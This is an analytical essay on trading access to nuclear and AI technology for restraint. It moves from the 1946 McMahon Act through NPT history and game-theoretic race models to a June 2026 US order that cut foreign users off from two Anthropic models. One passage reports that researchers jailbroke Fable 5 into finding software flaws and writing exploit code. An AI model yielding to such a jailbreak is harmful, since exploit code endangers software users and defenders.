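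Few people in London knew the terms either. A week later, in another Hansard exchange, Churchill accepted Attlee's account that the War Cabinet had heard only that some agreement existed. Churchill called the agreement solemn and official but acknowledged that secrecy had prevented ratification in either country. In Fearon's terms, the leaders had not tied their hands, because a promise carries little penalty for breaking it when neither the public nor the legislature knows about it. University of Toronto Libraries' *Origins of the Draft History* describes Churchill's plan to publicize the joint work through an official history, which he hoped would persuade Congress to relax the restrictions.

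But disclosure might not have saved the agreement in 1946. Truman had already refused to share plant designs that April, more than three months before he signed the Act. This makes it hard to accept Attlee's 1954 claim that the administration had been ready to honour the agreements and that the Senate had stopped it. When members of Congress knew the terms, the administration offered to end the agreement. In January 1948, Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett told the congressional atomic energy committee that officials had particularly wanted to remove Britain's say over the use of the bomb (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

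Uranium was Britain's best bargaining tool, and it brought the United States back to negotiations but did not restore the original promise. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, so Britain built up a stockpile of about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short. British negotiators arrived in Washington in late 1947 under instructions not to give up any of it. They eventually agreed to ship most of the stockpile abroad, let the United States have all of the Belgian Congo's production for two years, and give up Britain's veto over use of the bomb. In return, Britain got limited exchanges of information in nine areas. Lovett told Congress that the Americans stood to learn more from these exchanges than they gave. Arneson adds that the United States interpreted even this limited arrangement more narrowly than Britain wanted.

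### Whether Britain would have built a bomb anyway

A small group of British ministers formally approved the bomb in January 1947, five months after Truman signed the McMahon Act. Most of the evidence suggests that an earlier commitment, rather than the cut-off, led to this decision. Britain had decided in 1941 to acquire a bomb. According to Arneson, before the talks broke down in April 1946 it had also announced plans for large reactors to make plutonium for research and for eventual industrial or military use. In June, Attlee reminded Truman that the British programme would include large plants.

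There is some evidence the other way. Truman recalled that the British wanted either a supply of atomic weapons or the data to start making their own until international control took effect. Britain might therefore have had a smaller weapons programme if Washington had offered a reliable supply of American weapons, but it did not. The promise the United States broke covered the knowledge needed to build plants, and keeping it would probably have given Britain a bomb sooner.

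The cut-off therefore shows little about whether broken promises cause racing. It is better evidence that withdrawing access does not stop a capable partner with people already trained. William Penney, who led the British bomb's design, had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and he kept what he had learned there after Congress ended the sharing. Britain tested its bomb off Western Australia in October 1952.

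That success helped Britain regain access. Before he died that year, McMahon had said that a British test would make the question of cooperation more pressing. Congress had already allowed limited sharing of secret data in *Public Law 235* (1951), and it loosened the rules again in 1954. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, Congress changed the law once more. In July 1958 the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, still in force, that let them exchange weapon designs.

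The new promise had a much stronger legal basis than the old one. *United States Code, Title 42* now requires the president to find that sharing military nuclear data will promote American security without unreasonable risk, and the recipient must contribute materially to mutual defence. But the 1958 rules reserved help with weapon design for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, so an ally without a bomb could reasonably conclude that it would have to start building one before the United States would help.

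Britain soon depended on the United States for missiles instead. It had spent about £60 million on its own missile, Blue Streak, before abandoning it for the American Skybolt. In 1962, the United States decided to cancel Skybolt for its own reasons. At emergency talks that December, it promised Britain Polaris missiles. A record of the talks, published by the National Security Archive, mentions a feeling, shared by some Americans, that the McMahon Act had treated Britain harshly.

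### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

In December 1953, Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that nuclear powers share civilian technology and contribute nuclear material to an international agency. The plan, known as Atoms for Peace, led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Churchill noted that the plan now offered the whole world the commercial knowledge he had left to the American president's discretion at Quebec.

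The NPT of 1968 turned the exchange into general rules. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy, and members agree to help one another develop it. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such trades formally in *The IAEA Solution* and think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons.

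The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology overlap. A reactor produces plutonium as it runs, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium for use in new fuel or in a bomb. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, with further processing, weapons material. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't exclude either kind of plant. A country can also leave the treaty with three months' notice and keep what its engineers have learned.

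Suppliers did not reserve their help for the countries most likely to show restraint. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little evidence that non-proliferation norms explained who received help. A supplier can therefore write strict conditions into a promise of access and still choose its customers for other reasons.

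### Whether civilian help led to weapons programmes

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann used the same agreements and found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. On this evidence, Atoms for Peace worsened the spread of nuclear weapons it was meant to contain.

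Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked a narrower question by comparing countries with and without power reactors. He left out research reactors and agreements that never led to construction. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements on nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. Miller's basic comparisons appear below. A "country-year" is one country observed for one year, and the first two rows cover 1954 to 2000.

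| Outcome and measure | Without a nuclear energy programme | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Started seeking a bomb in a given year (energy programme means an operating reactor) | 0.25% of 5,606 country-years | 0.17% of 592 |
| Started seeking a bomb in a given year (reactors under construction also count) | 0.20% of 5,418 country-years | 0.51% of 780 |
| Acquired a bomb, among countries that sought one from 1954 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

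When reactors under construction are counted, the risk of starting a weapons programme appears more than twice as high with an energy programme. But the 0.51 per cent rate represents only four cases out of 780, and wealthier industrial countries are more likely both to build reactors and to be able to make bombs. Once Miller accounted for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40 per cent higher with an energy programme, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity alone multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of nine versions of the analysis, the estimates suggested that energy programmes reduced the risk, but none was statistically clear.

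So few countries have sought a bomb that the test could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. The comparison of success rates is even more fragile. If North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, counts as having an energy programme, the rates become 50 per cent with a programme and about 29 per cent without. The history of individual countries supports Miller more strongly. Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes and never sought a bomb. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it started seeking a bomb, and scholars dispute whether it wanted one.

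Miller's explanation is that an energy programme makes a country easier to watch and punish. Foreign contractors and inspectors visit its sites, and intelligence agencies know where to look. Most power reactors also need imported fuel, which sanctions can cut off. In the 1970s, the United States blocked or restricted sensitive exports to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Countries could avoid such pressure more easily without an energy programme. Israel built its reactor in secret, and American intelligence underestimated Iraq's weapons work partly because it expected Iraq to need a power reactor.

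Both findings can be true. Fuhrmann measures the spread of skills and equipment of many kinds, while Miller measures large facilities that usually depend on foreign suppliers and inspectors. Fuhrmann's result may also arise partly because countries that already wanted a bomb sought civilian help as a first step. Together, the studies suggest that help is more dangerous when the recipient can keep using it without the supplier, as India did.

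### India's test and the American rules of 1978

Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. The deal predated the IAEA's inspection system, so no international inspector checked what happened to the spent fuel. India separated plutonium from the fuel in its own plant and used it in an underground nuclear explosion in May 1974.

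India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its word. The promise had not defined peaceful use, so India could use civilian equipment for a bomb test and still argue that it had kept to the terms. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union were themselves exploring nuclear explosions for excavation and mining. Canada had warned India in advance that it would regard any explosion as a breach. It suspended its nuclear help within days, but India kept the reactor, the plutonium and its trained engineers. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not break that treaty.

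The test prompted the main exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common rules for nuclear exports. In 1978, Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. As Miller explains, the act made American nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition only in 1992.

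This changed the terms of existing supply agreements. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for two power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for thirty years. India had accepted safeguards at Tarapur and saw the demand to open its other facilities as a breach of contract. President Carter pushed through a last shipment in 1980 over strong opposition in Congress, and in 1982 France took over as supplier, which kept Tarapur running. The threat to cut off fuel therefore failed to make India accept the new condition, and American influence over India's programme shrank.

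The tougher policy also affected countries that had kept their promises. Japan had joined the NPT in 1976, but when it finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai the next year, it needed American consent to process American fuel, and got it only after months of negotiation. The American concern about plutonium was reasonable after India's test, but Japan learned that following the rules would not protect it if they changed. A supplier that wants the option to tighten its terms could limit this damage by stating in advance what would justify a change and how long existing customers would have to adapt.

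### What carries over to hosted models and released weights

Hosted AI resembles reactor fuel because the customer depends on continuing supply. Miller's argument that dependence restrains recipients may apply even more strongly to hosted models, since a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, while a hosted customer has no reserve. An AI provider can also inspect requests as they arrive, whereas nuclear inspectors often have to reconstruct events from records and samples.

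The same control means that hosted customers could lose access, as Britain did in 1946 and India did after 1978. A president or a company may promise access sincerely, but a later law can override the promise. Public terms and legislative approval would make such a promise more believable, although Congress could still change the law. Customers also need enough warning to find another supplier, as India had time to do.

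Nobody can recall released weights, so they are more like the Canadian reactor or the knowledge Penney took home from Los Alamos. A licence that forbids military use gives the developer about as much control as India's promise gave Canada, unless someone can check how the recipient uses the model. Weights are even harder to control than a reactor because anyone can copy them easily. A developer who wants restraint in return has to get it before the release, or make access to later models or chips depend on it.

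Fuhrmann's finding about training has a parallel in hosted AI models, whose weights stay with the provider. A country that uses them gains engineers who know how to build products around them, and it can use the models' answers to train a model of its own. It would keep both gains if the supplier cut off access, though it would still need a great deal of computing power to produce a frontier model. The supplier can therefore only partly undo the effects of granting access, and its influence will shrink as the customer learns.

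## Proposals to trade AI access for restraint

Several writers have adapted the nuclear bargain to AI, proposing that countries receive models, chips or a share of the profits in return for limiting frontier development or helping to enforce limits on others. The proposals set out in some detail what would happen to a recipient that cheats, but they offer recipients much less protection against a supplier that cheats.

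### The offers

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research group GovAI, lists three kinds of benefit a supplier could offer: inputs to AI development, such as chips, data and trained people; access for foreign users to its finished systems, through apps, APIs or published weights; and money, such as part of an AI company's profits. Much of this would be unconditional development aid. It becomes a trade when the supplier ties the benefits to safety rules, which the report suggests as a way to draw countries into international agreements.

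Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, published in Lawfare in 2024, centers on trading AI access for restraint. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate frontier AI at home and try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Sharing AI's benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation.

Haydn Belfield makes two proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The first is a Secure Chips Agreement, in which member countries would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The second is an American-led project in which allies and companies would jointly pay for frontier training runs and get access to the resulting models.

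Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sketched a more openly competitive plan in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would take the lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that joined it. The coalition would also "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*).

| Proposal | What the supplier promises | What the recipient does | What enforces the deal |
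|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional benefit sharing | Inputs, model access or money | Follows agreed safety rules | Loss of the benefits |
| Chips for Peace | A share of AI's benefits | Regulates frontier AI and helps stop dangerous capabilities from spreading | Loss of the benefits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Large quantities of the best AI chips | Regulates frontier training and accepts outside checks | Chip-producing countries stop exporting |
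| American-led allied project | Access to jointly funded models | Contributes money, chips, staff or energy | Allies can withdraw their contributions |
| Amodei's coalition | A share of AI's benefits | Joins and supports the coalition | The coalition's technical and military lead |

Only the allied project gives recipients an obvious way to punish the supplier. The Secure Chips Agreement gives suppliers the most power to punish recipients. Belfield points out that each generation of chips is soon out of date, so stockpiling would not help a country for long. The agreement would also need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as members. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. But if the suppliers broke their side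 of the bargain, customers would have no other source of chips.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that it could seem to divide countries unfairly into those allowed to have a technology and those that are not. Big importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it, and China might see it as another hostile act. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, while the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. That is a fair answer for Saudi Arabia but a weaker one for China, because Belfield thinks the agency that certifies compliance would probably consist of American allies.

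Both of his proposals assume that frontier AI will keep needing more and more computing power. He notes that if better algorithms made large clusters of chips unnecessary, there would be much less reason to adopt the proposals.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A supplier shares *benefits*, such as medical technology or monitored use of a model, when the recipient gains but the balance of power barely changes. It shares *power* when the recipient becomes much stronger relative to the supplier, for instance by getting model weights, offensive weapons or a veto over what the supplier trains next. The boundary is blurred, since a large enough gift of money could pay for a rival AI programme.

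A supplier can stay on the safer side of that boundary by offering a model that is a generation or two old, restricting it to a field such as health care, slowing it down or monitoring its use. But each of these limits makes the offer less attractive to a country considering whether to give up its own frontier programme.

Belfield's allied project might run its models centrally and give members API access, or it might send the weights to licensed organisations in each country and inspect them, much as the IAEA monitors reactor fuel. In either case, he expects the American government to make the main decisions after notifying or consulting the other members. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners paid different amounts and got different levels of access while the United States kept priority access to the aircraft. Allies would have real influence while the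 project needed their money and chips, but less once it had built what it needed.

Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. If the hardware worked, it would share power in a way the other offers do not, because any member could block a run instead of only protesting or leaving the project.

### When a leader keeps sharing

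Any country that gives up its own programme has to consider what will stop the supplier from dropping the deal once the supplier is far ahead. In Stafford and Trager's model of a technology race, the recipient's ability to start racing again keeps the supplier in the deal. This requires the leader to share knowledge, and the size of the gap between the two sides matters greatly.

The players are two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has some units of basic AI knowledge, and the leader starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has a fixed chance of producing a new unit of knowledge. It may also cause an accident that harms both states. Whichever state is then ahead decides how much knowledge to share. Using shared knowledge carries no new risk of accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

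Each unit of knowledge produces a benefit of α per period, which the leader keeps in full if it alone has the unit and splits equally with the laggard if both have it. Sharing a unit therefore moves α/2 from the leader to the laggard in every later period. The race ends when one state knows enough to build "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings the winner a gain and the loser a loss in every period afterwards. Neither state knows in advance how much knowledge that will take.

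Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, sharing stops for good and the states go back to competing. The deal makes the leader certain to win, while the laggard loses the final prize but gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is trying out new technology.

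In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. Research succeeds 40 per cent of the time and one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI, so a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average to reach it. Winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4.

| Gap at the start | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
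| 1 unit | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 units | Accepts the deal | Would share | Deal |
| 3 units or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard one unit behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while one three units behind isn't enough of a threat for the leader to offer it a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Lower stakes make a deal harder in this example. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from being overtaken and won't share at any gap.

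The effect appears only when the everyday benefits of AI are in a middle range. If they are small, a state that is far enough behind either drops out of the race without help or accepts shared technology. If they are very large, both states race regardless of the gap between them. The model therefore does not support a general rule on whether a leader should share. It also implies that a country too far behind to get an offer has a reason to speed up, much as an ally may get a firmer security guarantee by pursuing a nuclear programme.

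In this model, sharing technology works partly because it helps the laggard catch up, which is also the obvious objection to it. A laggard that can resume the race gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. Stafford and Trager show this by letting the leader pay with money instead. The gap then widens until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard expects this and would start racing before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and the deal may never begin. This happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. In other cases money works, including some where sharing technology does not.

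Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing the underlying knowledge. They do not model it separately, but it seems closer to money than to shared technology, because customers probably learn too little from a hosted model to keep pace with its maker. If so, the form of access that suppliers find safest is also the one they could most easily withdraw after winning the race.

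A laggard that receives shared technology may still cheat. In an extension of the model, it can do research secretly while continuing to receive the leader's discoveries, so it never falls further behind than it was at the start. Only an accident would reveal this research. Under some conditions the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share anything. But the laggard has no incentive to cheat, even without monitoring, in other cases, for example if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do great damage. If instead the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that the leader will share one unit of technology every few periods. Such a deal may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has discovered nothing or is holding back.

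In Stafford and Trager's model, each state keeps to the deal only while doing so serves its interests. The threat to resume racing is believable because racing is the best response once the other side has started. The leader shares benefits along the way but keeps the final discovery to itself, and the laggard accepts this because the earlier benefits are worth having. This works partly because the chance of a breakthrough stays constant in the model, so neither side can see the end approaching. A laggard that expected transformative AI within a year would have much less to gain from the sharing that remained.

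They see the same logic in the history of the NPT. The superpowers' first draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. The superpowers added the promise of civilian help in Article IV after other countries, several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade, demanded something in return. The historian Dane Swango disputes this reading, because the United States wasn't committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and it also shared technology with some countries that stayed outside the treaty.

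### What rivals learn about each other

Using the leader's best model also lets a country judge how far behind it is, which may lead it to take more or fewer risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a given research capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which reduces its performance in the race by the same amount. The better performer is more likely to win, and the winner then uses the technology safely with a probability equal to its safety level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and somewhere between 0 and 1 to its rival, with a lower value the more hostile the two states are. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

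Whether a state gains by cutting safety depends largely on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8, and each values a rival's safe victory at 0.5. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.6. If decisiveness is low (2 in their formula), a state that cuts its safety level to 0.7 raises its chance of winning only to 55 per cent, and its expected payoff falls to about 0.56. If decisiveness is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 73 per cent and its expected payoff to about 0.62.

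Telling each state how capable the other is can raise or lower risk. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. They cite Albert Einstein's 1947 remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. An offer of access might reassure states in the same way if it revealed a wide gap, but could increase risk if the gap were narrow.

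In their model, each state chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the other, so there are no promises to keep or break. The leader also cannot share its technology, which would change the gap as well as reveal it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, suggests that the effect of narrowing the gap depends on how hostile the two sides are. Between moderate adversaries, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up could make matters worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford's earlier work, a wide gap between bitter enemies was more dangerous than a narrow one.

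Information is more clearly helpful when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. In a simple case with a constant risk, suppose that racing adds two percentage points a year to both companies' profit growth compared with keeping pace with safety research. Both are then better off keeping pace if racing carries a risk of disaster above 2 per cent a year.

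The companies may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and restraint are both stable in a middle range of risk, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. Neither company has promised anything or gets access to the other's models, so restraint depends entirely on the shared danger and each company's ability to react. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress until it releases a product. For a supplier, this suggests that opening its models to a rival may be less useful than showing the rival its unreleased work.

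### What a promise of access does to a prisoner's dilemma

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Only one country can be first. It receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

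A country that accelerates while the other holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to hold back as long as the other does.

The RAND report doesn't give values for the letters. The figures below are invented, with A set to 10 and x to 0.25. The last column shows what happens if the winner promises to share enough of its technology to raise B from 4 to 7.

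| Choices | B = 4, c = 1 | B = 4, c = 2 | B = 7, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 7 each | 7 each | 8.5 each |
| One accelerates | 7.5 for it, 4.5 for the other | 6.5 for it, 3.5 for the other | 8.25 for it, 6.75 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 5 each | 7.5 each |

In the first column, a country gains by defecting, since it gets 7.5 instead of 7. In the second, the danger is greater, so the country no longer gains by defecting. In the third, the danger is the same as in the first, but the promise of access removes the incentive to defect by making it less bad to come second.

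The promise works only if both countries believe it. Let q be each country's estimate of the probability that the winner will share. Coming second is then worth 4 + 3q on average, and the temptation to accelerate disappears only if q is above two-thirds. A vaguer promise that both countries give a 50% chance of being kept would leave them in the prisoner's dilemma. Each country must also predict what the other will do after it has won the race and no longer needs cooperation. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this problem by compensating the laggard in advance.

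Even a fully believable promise does not guarantee restraint. In the last column, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because doing so yields 7.5 and holding back yields 6.75. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries would need both a reason to hold back and ways to verify that others are doing so. They do not assume that countries keep promises to hold back. But they take the values of coming first and second as given, so if B is high only because of a promise to share, they in effect assume that promise is kept.

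They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some return on AI in each round before AGI arrives. In the simplest version, each country picks a speed and sticks to it. Suppose the first column's figures apply again and going faster does not change the returns before AGI. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, access worth just 0.06 a round, given only to a country that holds back, would remove the temptation to accelerate. If the chance is 50 per cent, access would have to be worth more than 0.5 a round. A small amount of conditional access is therefore enough while AGI seems distant, but much more is needed as it approaches.

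In another version, if one country accelerates, both then accelerate permanently. Restraint can last under this threat if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the countries benefit more before it arrives by holding back together than by racing. The punishment works only if they can detect acceleration. The analysis also treats the two countries as equals who see the dangers the same way, which poorly describes most suppliers and recipients of AI.

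### States that want more than access

Some governments may race for reasons that access to AI does not address. Katzke and Futerman examine the case in which superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A state that believed this would find little reassurance in permission to use the leader's model. On this view, the two halves of Amodei's plan conflict, because a coalition that seeks military superiority gives outsiders a reason to race, and Chinese or Russian leaders could hardly regard a share of the economic benefits as adequate compensation.

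Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of concentrating power in the hands of whoever ran it. A government that cared most about survival would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected others to. They call this a "trust dilemma", and it is the same coordination game that the RAND report describes. Their remedy is to check that nobody is building superintelligence, and it does not depend on sharing the technology.

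Belfield's partial reply is that his allied project would make it harder for an American government to plan a surprise attack in secret, because the government would need the cooperation of several allies and companies. The project would also have to produce risk assessments and details of training runs for its own members, and could pass edited versions to its adversaries. This might reduce their fear of a sudden move, but it would not remove their fear of a lasting American lead.

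*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that many poorer countries want control over AI as well as the use of it, and that gifts from the United States or China may deepen their dependence. The paper compares their position to global health, where countries that supply genetic material for research have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. It suggests that India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, might have enough bargaining power to demand the means to develop frontier AI locally.

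Dennis and colleagues accept that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. They also warn that it may be redundant if ordinary trade spreads AI quickly. These two problems are hard to solve together when access is offered in exchange for restraint. A country that can already subscribe to a frontier model has no reason to give anything up for the same subscription, so the supplier must either offer something the market does not sell or threaten to cut off existing access. Offering more may involve sharing power, while threatening to cut off access gives the recipient another reason to build its own AI.

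## The June 2026 order cutting foreign users off from Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the United States barred every foreign national from two of the most capable AI models then available. The ban lasted 18 days and cut off allied governments and companies that already had access. It is the closest thing so far to a test of whether an unreliable supplier drives its customers to hedge or to build their own AI, although governments have had less than six months to respond.

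### From wider access to none

Until the order, allies' access had been growing. In April, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software before attackers could, and they found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced the programme's extension to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. These include France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, according to a Financial Times list quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic said it meant to add more overseas organisations later, but it did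 not guarantee how long access would last.

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the same day. Under the order, officials are to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. A developer may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or mention allies, and it creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

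On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the order in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to give access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for Americans too.

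The cut-off was sudden but narrow. Anthropic's other models kept working, and so did its competitors'. A French bank that had tried Fable 5 that afternoon could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that evening. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to build much on it. For two and a half weeks they had to use the next-best model instead of the best, a far smaller loss than an importer would suffer in a full cut-off. A mild reaction to this order would therefore be weak evidence of how allies would react to a severe one.

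### Why Washington acted

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) were also worried. The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

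Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. When it repeated the Amazon tests on weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic said researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

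Anthropic has an interest in this version of events, but it named the models it used, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons when it acted.

Both sides agree that the underlying model is dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* (Ferren) adds that the order was also reportedly issued because unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. If that is right, officials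 had reason to doubt the industry's control over who used such models, whatever they thought of the Amazon report.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic when other developers' models might have similar weaknesses.

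Whichever explanation is right, no ally had caused the cut-off or could end it. De Gaulle could restore his supplies in 1945 by withdrawing from the Aosta Valley, but Lutnick made no demands in his letter of the foreign users it affected.

### An export order for a remote service

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. It also relied on a power over emerging technologies in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had not used that power before. If Anthropic had broken the order, it could have faced criminal and civil penalties.

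The order's legal basis had two weaknesses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The second weakness is the idea that using a hosted model amounts to exporting it. Under Commerce's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if someone releases the technology or its source code. Fable 5 users never see the weights or the code, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

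The department's best reply would probably be that a foreign laboratory can extract some of the technology without touching the weights, by asking a model enough questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. Harvard Law Review compares this with software sold in the form a computer runs. An engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from such software, yet the rules do not treat giving the software to a foreigner as a deemed export.

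Members of Congress pressed the department about the new use of export controls in a letter of 18 June, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Legion Legaltech, a customer, filed suit on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

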